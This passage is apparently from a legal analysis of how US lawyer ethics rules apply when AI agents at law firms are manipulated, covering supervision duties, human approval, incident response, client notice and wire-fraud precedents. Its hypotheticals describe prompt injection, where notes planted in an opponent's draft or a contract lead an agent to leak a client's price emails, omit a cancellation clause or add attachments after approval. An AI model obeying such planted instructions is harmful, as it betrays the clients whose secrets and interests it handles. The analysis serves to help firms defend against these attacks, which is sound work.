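Calling the agent an assistant may help the accused lawyer, although it sounds stricter. Disciplinary counsel would have to prove that the lawyer's efforts were unreasonable, and could attribute the agent's act to the lawyer only by showing that the lawyer ordered it, ratified it or knew of it. The Oregon opinion describes the lawyer as "generally responsible" for a nonlawyer's conduct, which is broader than the ABA's text allows.

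California's Rule 1.1 forbids a failure of competence only if it is intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated, so an associate who carelessly trusts an agent once may not have broken it. The same associate could be in more trouble in a state that follows the ABA's wording, which has no such threshold. California's rule makes no mention of reasonable efforts, which makes the state's approach look harsher than it may be.

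Some vendors describe the duty as stricter than it is. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), which the legal software company Filevine supplied, calls the duty to supervise under Rules 5.1 and 5.3 "absolute", but both rules require only reasonable efforts. The article also claims that Opinion 512 says a lawyer who can't explain how a tool reached its output cannot meaningfully supervise it. The opinion's supervision section contains no such test, and almost every lawyer using a language model would fail it. The firm may still owe the client compensation, but that is a question of civil liability, not discipline.

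The duty of competence is a weaker basis for a charge when no lawyer was using the agent. Suppose the buyer's firm leaves its inbox agent running overnight and it leaks the price emails at 3 a.m. In *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* (2026), Joe Stephens argues that Rules 5.1 and 5.3 were designed for human subordinates, and that it is unclear who the supervising lawyer is when a system runs by itself overnight. Stephens works for Steno, a company that sells tools to lawyers.

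Existing rules can deal with much of this problem. The managers chose to give the firm an unattended agent, so its lack of limits is evidence against them under Rule 5.1(a), and under Rule 5.3(a) if nonlawyers set it up. Stephens also worries that a bar might hold the responsible partner strictly liable for every decision the software makes. California's proposed comment to Rule 5.1 calls only for reasonable efforts to establish policies and procedures, which is much less demanding than strict liability.

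The better view is that Rule 5.3 covers the people who configure, operate and supply the agent, while Rule 1.1 covers the lawyer's own use of it. This reading follows the rules' text and leaves few gaps. Mohebbi and Brewer report that California's ethics committee is also keeping the existing rules for now and proposing changes only to the comments, but accepts that it may need to change the rules if AI creates problems that the rules don't adequately address.

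### A paralegal deceived by a stranger

Even if the agent isn't legally an assistant, comparing it with one may help show what supervision should involve. Suppose a stranger calls the buyer's law firm, pretends to be the client's new finance director, and persuades a paralegal to email the price analysis. Nobody would discipline the supervising partner merely because the trick worked. Disciplinary counsel would ask whether the firm had trained the paralegal to expect such calls, why the paralegal had access to the analysis, and whether anyone had to check before it was sent.

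The same questions apply to an AI agent, with some adjustment. The firm can't rely on instructing the agent to distrust text from strangers, but it can train the agent's users, restrict the files it can open and require approval for what it sends. It can also test the agent with notes that contain planted instructions, much as many firms test their staff with fake scam emails.

The comparison becomes misleading when lawyers use it to assign responsibility. Rule 5.3(c) depends on whether the assistant's conduct would have been a violation if a lawyer had done it. A lawyer who fell for the telephone call might have been blameless, depending on the precautions. But no lawyer would supply the buyer's secrets in response to a note in the seller's draft unless the lawyer was betraying the client. Applying the rule to the agent's conduct would therefore treat a security failure as a betrayal, even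 though software has no loyalty. It makes more sense to judge what the people around the agent did.

Human mistakes also vary more than an agent's. If 20 paralegals each receive the same deceptive call and each has a 10 percent chance of believing it, the firm should expect two leaks, and the other 18 paralegals may well warn their colleagues. Now suppose one agent handles all 20 matters, and a particular planted note has a 10 percent chance of working on it. If the note works the same way every time, the expected number of leaks is still two, but the firm has a 90 percent chance of none and a 10 percent chance of 20. ACEDS's *Agentic AI Liability* describes an accidental failure of this kind, in which an agent misapplies a filter and leaves relevant documents out of discovery in several cases before anyone notices.

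Supervisors also rely on their staff to report anything odd. A paralegal may mention that the new finance director sounded nervous, or ask why he needed the file so quickly. A manipulated tool may return a fluent summary with no sign of trouble, unless it displays an alert as Galileu did in Brazil. "Nobody raised a concern" is therefore a reasonable argument from a partner who supervised a paralegal, but a weak one if the work was done by an agent that had no way to raise concerns.

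A partner has good reason to trust a paralegal after five years of careful work, but less reason to trust an AI tool after five years of good summaries, because the vendor may have changed the model and the tool may never have processed a document designed to manipulate it.

### How much protection does human approval give?

Most of the guidance on agents, including Alabama's, relies on a person to approve what the agents do. Filevine's article proposes a "human release click" before an agent emails a client, an opponent or a court. An approval step will stop some attacks, but only if the person checks each action closely and is willing to reject it.

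People find it difficult to overrule a system that is usually right. For a study published in the journal Radiology in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20 percent correctly, and the most experienced about 46 percent.

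These percentages don't transfer to law firms. Classifying a mammogram is harder than noticing an unexpected email attachment, so a lawyer whose screen clearly shows the attachment might do much better. But 30 percent of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, which gave the radiologists repeated reasons for suspicion that a lawyer who sees one manipulated draft a year wouldn't have. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that experienced professionals will catch an error because catching it is their job.

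A second approver may catch fewer bad drafts than a firm expects. If each of two lawyers misses half of the bad drafts, and their mistakes are independent, a quarter get through. More may get through in practice, because both lawyers see the same screen and each may relax knowing the other is checking. If the screen leaves out the attachments, neither lawyer will catch a leak in them.

A lawyer may also approve a task without knowingly approving everything the agent does to complete it. The Oregon opinion explains that an agent can divide a goal into smaller tasks and create other agents to do them without asking anyone. An agent told to engage a client might send an engagement letter without the lawyer's knowledge. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports a similar example, in which an agent managing a lawyer's calendar might assign other agents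 to review email and to record and transcribe meetings.

Stephens criticised the March draft of California's comment on competence, which would have required lawyers to verify "any output". He objects that a lawyer who checks only an agent's final product may miss errors in earlier steps, while retracing every step would mean the agent saves no time. The June version instead calls for professional judgment about all aspects of the technology's use, including its inputs. ACEDS says some firms already put checks at the main decision points, sample the rest and have the system flag defined warning signs for a person, and the June version leaves room for this approach.

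The buyer's lawyer can intervene most usefully when the agent is about to move from reading the seller's draft to searching the client's emails. Reviewing contract wording rarely requires that search, so a request to approve it would look odd. Once the reply is ready, the lawyer sees only a polite email and a marked-up contract.

Some tasks are better banned outright than left to a lawyer's approval. Under the Florida proposal, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. A Florida Bar committee is due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December, with a final vote likely in the spring. A ban that the software enforces is just as effective when the person supervising is tired, but it also rules out work the agent would have done well.

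A firm could test its approvals by adding 30 test drafts with wrong attachments to the normal queue over several months and counting how many its lawyers approve. If they approve 12, approval stops only about 60 percent of an obvious kind of error, and the firm needs tighter access limits. The result would help show reasonable efforts if the firm acted on it, but would be damaging if the firm did nothing. An investigator can also check the times in the approval log. Forty approvals in two minutes leave three seconds for each, too little time to open an attachment.

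### A clause missing from due diligence

Suppose the buyer's firm uses an AI tool for due diligence, the investigation of a company before a purchase. The seller supplies 500 contracts. One is with the company's largest customer, which provides 40 percent of its revenue and can cancel if the company changes hands. Someone on the seller's side has hidden an instruction in that contract for AI tools to leave out the cancellation clause. The tool's summary gives the price and renewal date but omits the right to cancel. The associate copies the summary into the report, the deal partner sends the report to the buyer, and the customer cancels a week after the sale.

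The tool's filter had detected the hidden text. It recorded a warning in an administrator's log, but the IT manager had muted those warnings months earlier because harmless text layers in scanned documents kept triggering them.

The managing partner bought the tool but never worked on the deal. Disciplinary counsel would have to show that the firm lacked reasonable measures under Rule 5.1(a) or 5.3(a). The best evidence of that is the muted warnings, because no lawyer had decided who should receive them or whether IT could turn them off. *When Ethics Opinions Play Catch-Up*, a critique of the New York City Bar's AI opinion, asks whether the managing partner, the IT director or the ethics partner is responsible for AI oversight, and warns that without clear roles everyone assumes somebody else is handling it. Alabama suggests appointing an AI compliance coordinator. Appointing one wouldn't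 remove the managing partner's duty, but it would be evidence of a reasonable effort if the coordinator received the warnings.

**The deal partner** directly supervised the associate and also owed the buyer competent work. The partner should have told the associate to read the contract worth 40 percent of revenue in full, or asked whether anyone had, but didn't need to reread all 500 contracts. The case against the partner is stronger if the partner sent the report knowing that the associate had relied on the summary. The partner would then have known of the associate's failure while there was time to correct it, which satisfies the knowledge test in Rule 5.1(c). If the partner had told the associate not to open the contracts because the client wouldn't pay for it, counsel could argue that the partner ordered the violation.

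The associate can't avoid responsibility just by blaming the tool or the partner. For a minor equipment lease, the partner's instruction to rely on summaries might be a reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty, particularly as Opinion 512 accepts less checking for tools that have proved reliable. Rule 5.2 would then protect the associate. It's hard to see how the same instruction could be reasonable for the largest customer's contract. Even then, a junior associate with no training on the tool should get a lighter sanction than the partner who failed to supervise them.

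The IT manager is not a lawyer, so the disciplinary authority has no licence to act against. The partners are not automatically treated as knowing what the manager knew, and Rule 5.3(c) requires that a lawyer actually knew. No lawyer saw the warnings, so the charge would have to be that the lawyers failed to supervise the manager or to set up a way for security warnings to reach them. The inquiry would be the same if an outside contractor ran the system, because under the comment that Missouri has adopted, managing lawyers' duties extend to nonlawyers outside the firm who work on its matters.

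Changing a few facts would change who should be charged. Suppose the firm had a rule that a lawyer must read the ten most valuable contracts in full, trained everyone on it, and sent hidden-text warnings to the lawyers on the matter. Suppose the deal partner had assigned the largest customer's contract to the associate, who dismissed the warning, read only the summary, and reported reading the full contract. The managing partner and the deal partner would then have a good defense to a supervision charge, even though the buyer suffered the same loss. The associate would face a charge of dishonesty as well as incompetence.

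## What the lawyer must do once the attack is found

A law firm may have broken no rule when a planted note manipulates its AI tool into revealing a client's secrets. Once someone at the firm notices, however, the firm has new duties, whether or not it was careful. The State Bar of California doesn't set out what to do when an AI agent's safeguards fail, so lawyers have to work mainly from two 2018 ABA opinions, one on data breaches and one on lawyers' own mistakes.

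### Stopping the tool and keeping the evidence

Under the American Bar Association's *Lawyers' Obligations After an Electronic Data Breach or Cyberattack* (Formal Opinion 483, 2018), the duty of competence requires a lawyer who detects or suspects a breach to act reasonably and promptly to stop it and limit the damage. Because suspicion is enough, the firm shouldn't leave an agent running while an expert works out whether it followed the note. Someone has to revoke the agent's access to the mailbox, the client files and the web, because closing the chat window won't stop an agent that has scheduled tasks or started other agents.

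The opinion lets the lawyer choose the method but recommends a written response plan that names the people responsible and their backups. Chandler suggests that the plan also list the firm's forensic and insurance contacts, and notes that documenting the response helps to show diligence.

A hasty response can destroy evidence. Deleting the agent's account may delete its logs, so the firm should suspend the account instead. It should also save the hostile email and its attachment in their original formats, export the logs, and ask the vendor in writing to halt any scheduled deletion. Forwarding the email to colleagues may expose their AI agents to the planted instructions, so it is safer to keep it in a folder that no AI tool can open.

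The duty to preserve this material comes from Model Rule 3.4(a), which forbids lawyers from unlawfully destroying or concealing potential evidence, and from civil courts' power to penalise a party that destroys evidence once a lawsuit is foreseeable. The firm may be the defendant in that lawsuit, so it has to preserve even evidence that could be used against it.

### Finding out which matters the attack touched

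Under Opinion 483, the lawyer must gather enough information to be sure the intrusion has stopped, and then determine, as far as reasonably possible, what the intruder got. After a leak, this means checking which files the agent opened and what information left the firm. If the attack slanted a summary, the lawyer should review other documents from the same sender and any advice that relied on the tool's account of them. The firm should start with clients who are about to sign or file something.

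Lawyers must also make reasonable efforts to monitor their systems and outside vendors for breaches. Failing to spot an intrusion immediately isn't necessarily a violation, because a skilled intruder can hide. The ABA sees a potential violation when a lack of reasonable effort causes the breach. That wording doesn't fit late detection well, because muting a warning doesn't cause the first leak, though it can easily cause a second.

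### When a leak requires notice

Opinion 483 defines a data breach as an event that compromises or destroys material confidential client information, or significantly impairs the lawyer's ability to do the work. The lawyer must tell a current client about a breach that involves, or has a substantial likelihood of involving, that client's material information. The price emails in the contract example plainly qualify as material information.

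The lawyer must at least tell the client that someone gained unauthorised access to the client's information, or that the lawyer reasonably suspects it. The lawyer must also describe the extent of the loss, as far as it is known or the lawyer can reasonably find out, or explain that reasonable efforts failed to determine it. The ABA recommends, but does not require, describing the plan for recovering the information and improving security. The lawyer must then keep the client informed of material developments in the investigation.

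A lawyer who took good precautions must still disclose the attack. The American Bar Association says that Comment 18's protection for reasonable efforts doesn't extend to the duty to notify, and that inadequate disclosure can amount to "deceit by silence".

Former clients have weaker protection. Rule 1.9(c) forbids a lawyer to reveal a former client's information but doesn't cover what the lawyer must do after somebody else obtains it, and the ABA's committee declined to create a duty that isn't in the rules. The committee encourages firms to agree with clients, before the work ends, on what will happen to their electronic files. Privacy statutes, contracts or negligence law may still require notice.

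### When a mistake requires notice

Formal Opinion 481 applies to the lawyer's own errors. A lawyer who believes they may have made a material error must tell a current client. The Law for Lawyers Today (2018) quotes the opinion's definition, under which an error is material if a disinterested lawyer would conclude that it is reasonably likely to harm or prejudice the client, or if it would reasonably cause a client to consider ending the representation even without harm.

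The ABA's test for disclosing an error doesn't require the client to have a viable malpractice claim. The Minnesota Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board's *Disclosing errors* refers to both the ABA's test and a "reasonable basis for a non-frivolous malpractice claim." The ABA's test is better for clients, because an error can damage their position in ways they could never prove in court.

The lawyer must notify the client promptly, but according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers must inform current clients when they make material errors*, whether the lawyer may fix the error first depends on the facts. The lawyer can spend an hour comparing the drafts before calling if the buyer signs next month, but should call immediately if the buyer signs in ten minutes.

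Opinion 481 creates no duty to former clients, because Rule 1.4 never mentions them. Oddly, a lawyer who discovers the missing liability cap the day before the representation ends must tell the buyer, but a lawyer who discovers it a day later need not. The buyer may remain a current client after the closing date, however. A client with any open matter at the firm is still a current client, and someone who hires the firm only from time to time may be one too, depending on what that person reasonably expects. If the firm is still handling a price adjustment after the sale, it must tell the buyer about the missing cap.

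The ABA's Opinion 520, issued in January 2026, may give some help to a former client who asks questions. According to its abstract, reproduced in *ABA Publishes a new Ethics Opinion* (2026), a lawyer must sometimes provide important information that the lawyer acquired during the representation and that is unavailable elsewhere. But the ABA Journal's *Lawyers must provide information to former clients but there are limits* reports that this duty doesn't extend to an inquiry involving a malpractice investigation, and the buyer's questions would probably become one. In that case, the firm may decline to answer, but it may not lie.

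### Attacks that fit neither opinion

A slanted summary is not a breach of data, since the seller learned nothing from it. Opinion 483's definition also covers events that impair a firm's ability to do its work, but that part is aimed at ransomware and wrecked systems. A lawyer could argue that the summary impaired the firm's work too, although the buyer's lawyer could still have opened the contract and read it.

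Opinion 481 fits better when the attack leads to wrong advice. Its test is based on the effect on the client, and the buyer received wrong advice whoever was to blame, so the lawyer would have a weak objection in saying that the attacker made the error. If the attack causes a leak instead, the lawyer's advice and the marked-up draft may contain no mistakes, and Opinion 483 is the better source of the duty.

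The two opinions also differ in how they treat suspicion. Opinion 483 expressly requires notice of a reasonably suspected disclosure. Opinion 481's headnote refers to a lawyer who "may have" erred, but JD Supra's *ABA Explains When a Lawyer Must Tell a Client About a Mistake* says the opinion doesn't address a lawyer who is merely concerned about a possible mistake. A lawyer who finds a planted note often has only that concern. The practical response is to check the draft at once, which should settle whether the advice was wrong, long before anyone can prove what caused the omission.

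| What the lawyer finds | Closest authority | Must the client hear about it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the price emails to the seller | Opinion 483 | Yes |
| The summary omitted the cap, and the buyer signed | Opinion 481 | Yes, if the buyer is still a client |
| The summary omitted the cap, but the buyer has not signed | Rule 1.4 | Yes, because the lawyer must correct the advice |
| The draft contained a note, but the tool ignored it | Rule 1.4 | Probably, if the client is still dealing with the sender |

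Neither opinion requires a lawyer to tell the client about a failed attack. Rule 1.4 probably does, because a buyer deciding how to deal with the seller would want to know that the seller's side had tried to hide a contract term. The duty is less likely to apply to a crude attack in a bulk email that has nothing to do with the client's matter.

### When the client may have a claim against the firm

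If the buyer may have a claim against the lawyer, the lawyer has a personal interest in avoiding liability. That interest is a conflict under Rule 1.7 if there is a significant risk that it will limit what the lawyer does for the client. The lawyer may then continue only if the lawyer reasonably believes the work will still be competent and diligent, and if the client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

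The North Carolina State Bar applies these rules to a lawyer's own error. When the lawyer and client both want to repair the damage, as they often do, the lawyer can usually continue the representation if the client consents. If the client's objective cannot be achieved, the lawyer must disclose the error and end the representation. For example, a buyer who hasn't signed the contract can still negotiate over the cap, but one who signed last month may need a different lawyer to seek a way out of it.

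In North Carolina the lawyer must disclose the facts of the error and recommend independent legal advice about its consequences. The lawyer should not say whether the client has a malpractice claim, because the lawyer has an interest in the answer. The lawyer shouldn't admit liability either. Womble Bond Dickinson's *You Make a Mistake. Should You Continue to Represent the Client?* warns that an admission would probably void the firm's insurance cover. The lawyer should still be specific about the error. "The summary we relied on omitted a new cap on the seller's liability" gives the client a fact they need without conceding negligence.

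An AI attack makes the conflict worse because the firm controls most of the evidence. The firm would benefit from tests showing that the note caused the omission, since it could then blame the seller, while the buyer might do better with evidence that nobody read the draft. The firm should therefore keep an unaltered copy of the logs for the buyer's new lawyer to examine. It also should not bill the buyer for the tests. North Carolina forbids lawyers from charging for work needed to mitigate their own errors.

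The firm can get advice before speaking to the client. The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 789* (2005) allows a firm to consult its own in-house counsel about a current client's matter without creating an impermissible conflict. California's committee agrees, according to JD Supra's *California State Bar Formal Opinion No. 2019-197*, but says the lawyer must disclose any conflict the advice reveals.

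### Correcting a court filing

Suppose a research agent followed instructions on a web page and the lawyer then signed a brief stating the opposite of the truth. Rule 3.3(a)(1) requires the lawyer to correct a false statement of material fact or law that the lawyer made to the court. The duty begins when the lawyer knows the statement is false and lasts until the proceeding ends. It applies even if the correction reveals confidential client information. The State Bar of California requires lawyers to correct misleading statements to the court whether or not a person was directing the AI tool when it produced them.

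An omission is harder to classify. Lawyers don't normally have to volunteer facts that hurt their clients, so a brief that leaves one out may need no correction if it isn't misleading. But Rule 3.3(a)(2) requires lawyers to disclose directly adverse legal authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the opponent hasn't cited it. A lawyer who learns that an agent suppressed such a case has to disclose that case to the court.

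The lawyer should tell the client first. The North Carolina State Bar says that copying the client on a motion to undo an error isn't enough when the client would lose a significant right if the motion failed. The client may prefer that another lawyer make the motion, but can't veto a correction that Rule 3.3 requires.

Correcting a filing promptly can also limit sanctions, since federal Rule 11 provides a 21-day period for withdrawal, but it won't necessarily excuse the original filing. Since June 2026, New York's state courts have allowed lawyers to use AI without disclosing it but required them to review their filings carefully, according to the New York Unified Court System's *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026). A judge there may still ask whether a careful review would have caught the problem.

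### Should the lawyer tell the other side?

In the contract example, no general rule requires the buyer's lawyer to tell the seller about the planted note. Opinion 483 addresses only duties to clients. A known attempt to divert a payment raises a separate duty to warn. The attack is information relating to the representation, so the lawyer needs the buyer's express or implied authority to reveal it. The buyer might want to confront the seller, or might prefer to demand the removal of the cap without mentioning the note.

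A leak leaves less time for strategy, because the seller's lawyer may be reading the emails. A quick request for their return also helps protect privilege. The buyer's lawyer should call the client, get permission and make the request the same morning.

If the seller's lawyer planted the note, Rule 8.3 would normally require a report to the disciplinary authority, since the deceit raises a substantial question about that lawyer's honesty. But the rule exempts information protected by Rule 1.6, so the buyer's lawyer would need the client's consent to report. The rule also applies only to a lawyer who knows of the violation, and finding the note in the seller's draft doesn't prove who put it there.

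In court cases, by contrast, Rule 3.3(b) requires a lawyer who knows that a person has engaged in criminal or fraudulent conduct related to the proceeding to take reasonable remedial measures, including disclosure to the court if necessary. "A person" is broad enough to include an opponent. Whether a hidden instruction that fooled nobody is fraud may depend on the state's definition. Even so, a lawyer who finds a command aimed at AI tools in a court filing should normally raise it, because the judge may have a tool that processes the same document.

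### What may outsiders learn?

The lawyer may want help from the police, the vendor and the firm's insurer, but Rule 1.6 applies to anything the lawyer discloses to them. Before contacting the police without the client's consent, the lawyer must consider whether the client would object, whether disclosure would harm the client, and whether it might end the breach or recover the information. The American Bar Association then permits the lawyer to disclose only what is reasonably necessary to end the breach or recover the information. The buyer might well object to a police report that could delay the purchase.

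The ABA's Opinion 515 allows lawyers to report crimes that clients commit against them, but this doesn't help much against an opponent or a stranger. It could matter when an AI agent signs up new clients. According to the ABA Journal's *ABA ethics opinion addresses how to handle criminal offenses*, someone who poses as a client solely to defraud the lawyer is not a prospective client. The lawyer would therefore owe that person no confidentiality as a prospective client.

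A vendor investigating the attack usually needs the planted text, the model version and the times of the agent's actions. It doesn't need the buyer's highest price, so the firm can remove names and figures. The vendor may also later be the firm's opponent in a dispute over who pays.

An insurer may ask for more information. The North Carolina State Bar advises lawyers to consult the insurer before telling the client about an error, but its *RPC 77* finds no exception to confidentiality for securing insurance cover. It would let the lawyer reveal to defence counsel only what the policy absolutely requires. A first notice can often describe the event without identifying the client.

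Every state also has a breach-notification law that may require a report. These laws generally protect personal information such as Social Security or bank account numbers. Florida's generally gives 30 days from when a business determines, or has reason to believe, that a breach occurred. The price emails alone probably wouldn't trigger such a law, but an attachment with employees' payroll details could. Rule 1.4 may require a call to the client the same day, and meeting a statutory deadline doesn't satisfy it.

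### The first three days of one incident

Suppose the buyer's firm limited its agent to this deal and required a lawyer to approve every message. A flaw the vendor had not disclosed let the agent add attachments after approval. At 4:40 p.m. on Monday, the agent sent the seller's lawyer three emails about the buyer's highest price. The planted note also made it omit the liability cap from its summary. The buyer plans to sign on Friday.

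| Time | What the firm does | Main source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9:10 a.m. | An associate notices the attachments. IT suspends every agent that has the same feature | Rules 1.1 and 1.6(c) |
| 9:30 a.m. | IT saves the original email, the draft, the reply and the logs, and asks the vendor to halt deletion | Rule 3.4(a) and the civil duty to preserve evidence |
| 10:15 a.m. | The partner tells the buyer which emails went out and to whom, and advises against discussing price for now. The buyer authorises a request for their return | Rule 1.4 and Opinion 483 |
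| 10:45 a.m. | The partner asks the seller's lawyer to stop reading the emails and return them | Rule 1.1 |
| 2 p.m. | The associate compares the drafts and finds the cap. The partner calls the buyer again | Rule 1.4 and Opinion 481 |
| Wednesday | IT compares approved and sent messages in every matter. The firm gives the buyer a written account, recommends independent advice and asks for consent to continue. It notifies its insurer without naming the buyer | Rules 1.4, 1.6 and 1.7, and the insurance policy |
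| Thursday | The buyer takes independent advice, consents in writing and postpones signing. The firm sends a corrected list of changes without charge and checks the emails for personal information | Rules 1.1 and 1.7, and state breach laws |

The partner makes the first call before anyone knows about the cap or has checked other matters. If the partner waited for a complete account, the buyer could discuss price on Tuesday with a seller who already knows the buyer's limit.

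### When the response becomes the violation

Suppose the partner waits nine days, then writes that the firm "experienced a technical issue with a third-party platform" and has "no evidence of misuse". By then the buyer has signed at its highest price, with the cap in place. The firm's precautions may still give it a good defence to a charge under Rule 1.6(c), but the delay and the vague letter breach Rule 1.4, because the buyer couldn't make an informed decision without knowing who had the emails. The firm also breached its duties by continuing to act on the deal without consent to its conflict.

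If the partner knew where the emails had gone, the letter may also be deceit under Rule 8.4(c). The ABA's sanctions standards generally call for suspension when a lawyer knowingly deceives a client and causes injury, and for disbarment if the lawyer meant to benefit from the deceit and the injury was serious. Minnesota Lawyer (2023) adds that failing to disclose a material error can bring liability for malpractice or breach of fiduciary duty.

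Firms have good reason to hesitate before notifying clients, since early reports are often wrong and a mistaken notice can alarm clients for nothing, but they can notify them in stages. In October 2026, callers posing as IT staff broke into four large Canadian law firms. Bressler (2026), in *Four Canadian Law Firms Hacked*, quotes the Globe and Mail's report that about a week later, lawyers at the firms knew which clients were affected but were often still waiting for details. One of the firms, Bennett Jones, publicly described the kinds of information involved, said its document system was unaffected, and promised to contact certain clients as it identified them. Canadian rules govern those firms, but staged notice like this would also fit Opinion 483, which lets lawyers report suspicions and requires them to follow up.

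Longer delays are already leading to lawsuits. Bressler also reproduces an account of a proposed class action against the American law firm Dill Dill Stonbraker & Hutchings. According to the firm's notice, unauthorised access occurred in October and November 2025, and the firm determined on 1 June 2026 that personal information may have been affected. The notice is dated 22 October, 143 days later, and the plaintiff sued five days after that. The court has not yet decided whether the firm did anything wrong. A firm in that position will want a dated record of what it was still investigating during those months and why it could not have told its clients sooner.

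## What discipline for email fraud implies for AI tools

Disciplinary authorities have published no decision about a lawyer whose AI tool sent money to a thief, but they have dealt with many lawyers who did so themselves because of a fraudulent email. North Carolina has the fullest record of these cases. Its State Bar began warning lawyers about the fraud in 2015, dismissed the first complaints with letters of warning, and four years later started disciplining lawyers for the same mistake.

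Most of these cases are decided mainly under Rule 1.15, which requires a lawyer to hold other people's money in a trust account, keep accurate records of it and pay it promptly to whoever is entitled to it. If the buyer's firm in the contract example held $2 million to pay the seller at closing and a thief diverted it, the firm could replace the money. But nobody can undo the leak of the price emails, so the payment cases are a better guide to thefts of money than to leaks of confidential information.

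### When the lawyer must replace stolen money

The North Carolina State Bar set out the basic positions in 2015 Formal Ethics Opinion 6, which it adopted that October, according to Lawyers Mutual's *Two Ethics Opinions on Wire Fraud Are Must-Reads*. The opinion covers three kinds of theft.

In one case, a stranger prints copies of a lawyer's trust account cheques and makes them out to himself, and the bank honours some of them. The lawyer kept proper records, reconciled the account, supervised the staff who worked on it and had no opportunity to prevent the theft, so the lawyer doesn't have to replace the money.

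In another, a hacker breaks into the firm's network and transfers out the whole balance. The lawyer again owes nothing, provided the firm's security was reasonable. The Bar relies on its 2011 opinion on online banking for the details of what is reasonable. That opinion calls for strong passwords, encryption, security software, advice from an IT consultant and staff training, and for the lawyer to study the risks regularly.

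The lawyer does have to pay in the remaining case, a property sale. A hacker gets into the email of someone involved and creates an address that differs by one letter from the seller's or the estate agent's. Writing from that address, the hacker asks the lawyer to wire the proceeds instead of mailing the usual cheque. The lawyer does so without telephoning the seller. The bank refuses to reverse the transfer and won't discuss it without a subpoena. The Bar reasons that calling the number on file or checking the email address was a reasonable precaution that could have prevented the theft. The lawyer can get the money back if the bank later proves liable or insurance covers the loss.

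In the cheque and network cases, a careless lawyer has to replace the stolen money only if the carelessness was "a proximate cause" of the theft, meaning a cause close enough to count in law. A firm that never reconciled its account has broken Rule 1.15, but it may not have to replace the money if the hacker got in through a flaw that reconciliation would not have revealed.

After a theft, even a blameless lawyer must investigate, pursue the bank and any insurer, work with the police, and prevent one client's money from covering another's cheques, for instance by asking the bank to stop payment. The lawyer need not replace the stolen money, even if cheques already written will bounce, but may do so despite the usual ban on mixing personal and client money. The lawyer must also tell the affected clients, postpone their matters where that would protect them, and report the theft to the Bar.

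A note at the top limits the opinion to professional responsibility and disclaims any view on legal liability. Even if the Bar would not require a lawyer to replace the money, the lawyer could still lose a civil suit over it.

The firm has to make the confirming call itself. In an early alert to North Carolina lawyers, Bolac, the Bar's trust account compliance counsel, described a firm that required confirmation by both email and telephone. The thieves had read the seller's email and knew enough to impersonate her, so they emailed the firm and then called it. Bolac advised firms to make the call themselves, using the number in the client file even if the email gives a different one.

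### Money stolen before it reaches the lawyer

A thief can also target the client. In the North Carolina State Bar's 2020 Opinion 5, a lawyer sent a house buyer an opening letter with instructions for wiring the purchase money. In it, the lawyer warned of wire fraud, told the buyer to phone the office before sending anything, and said the instructions would never change by email. On closing day the buyer left a voicemail asking about the wire. Minutes later the buyer received a fraudulent email with new instructions and followed them.

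The lawyer had broken no rule. Rule 1.15 didn't apply because the lawyer had never held the money, and the letter satisfied the duties of competence and communication. On the same facts, a lawyer who gave no warning and had made no effort to learn about the fraud would have violated the rules. A warning at the foot of every email is enough only if the lawyer tells the client to read it, and the lawyer still has a duty to give a warning even if the buyer's bank or estate agent has given one.

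The letter might not protect a firm whose own AI tool gave out the wrong account number. In the Bar's example, neither the lawyer nor anyone under the lawyer's direction sent the false email. But if a planted note makes the firm's client chatbot give out a thief's bank details, the false instructions come from the firm, and a buyer who trusts them is following the firm's letter. The same is true if the buyer telephones as instructed and an AI agent gives the false details.

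### Red flags

The Alaska Bar Association's *A Lawyer's Duty to Safeguard Client Trust Funds* (2025) gives the clearest account of when a deceived lawyer is at fault. In its hypothetical, a stranger in another jurisdiction emails a lawyer, Robin, about collecting a debt. Robin writes one demand letter and the debtor pays at once by cheque. The client presses hard for the money, so Robin transfers it, less her fee. A week later she finds that the cheque has bounced. The client and the debtor have vanished, and money belonging to Robin's other clients is gone.

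Robin ignored three red flags: an unfamiliar client who wrote mostly by email or text, a fast payment for very little work, and pressure to pay out before the cheque cleared. The duty to deliver money promptly does not excuse this, because a lawyer should first take all reasonable steps to make sure the money is really in the account and going to the right place.

The Alaska Bar Association sees the strongest case for demanding care when a scam follows a pattern that competent lawyers know or should know, looks suspicious on its face, and can be avoided "through the exercise of basic care". It adds that lawyers are not guarantors and cannot prevent every fraud.

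In a later opinion, the North Carolina State Bar reasoned in much the same way about fake cashier's cheques. It considered a lawyer who rang his bank, heard that the funds were "available", and paid them out without asking what that meant. The cheque came from a foreign bank and was dated before the debtor first spoke to the lawyer. No single oddity might have been enough to alert him, but together they should have. After at least ten years of public warnings, his reliance on the cheque was "unexcused". Although he had replaced the money, reported himself and expressed remorse, he had violated the rules on competence, diligence and safekeeping.

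This lawyer and the one in the 2015 opinion were both victims of counterfeit cheques. The forger in 2015 dealt only with the bank, but the forger in this case needed the lawyer to accept a cheque and act on it.

Other authorities have taken a similar position. New York City's Formal Opinion 2015-3 requires lawyers who fall for internet scams to tell any clients who lost money as a result. Wisconsin has disciplined a lawyer in private reprimand 2024-OLR-08, which the Alaska opinion quotes for the view that regulators now expect lawyers to be "alert for red flags signaling such scams" and to train their staff. The Wisconsin Court System's *News & events* page describes what appears to be the same case, in which a Supreme Court referee privately reprimanded a lawyer for failing to safeguard client funds.

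The case for discipline usually rests on a known pattern of fraud, visible warning signs and a simple check that nobody made. This reasoning suits a person who reads a message and decides how to respond, but it doesn't explain North Carolina's hacked-network case, where the lawyer had no message to read. There the Bar looks at the firm's precautions before the attack, so a firm with poor security could owe the money even if it missed no warning signs. Both approaches matter for AI tools because a planted note can deceive a tool without giving a person anything suspicious to notice.

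### Three ways an AI tool could lose the $2 million

Suppose the buyer's firm uses an AI agent to help with payments. The thief is an outsider who has broken into the email of the seller's accountant.

| What happens | Closest North Carolina case | Must the firm replace the money? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder breaks into the vendor's servers, takes the firm's bank credentials and empties the trust account | The hacked network | Not if the firm took reasonable care |
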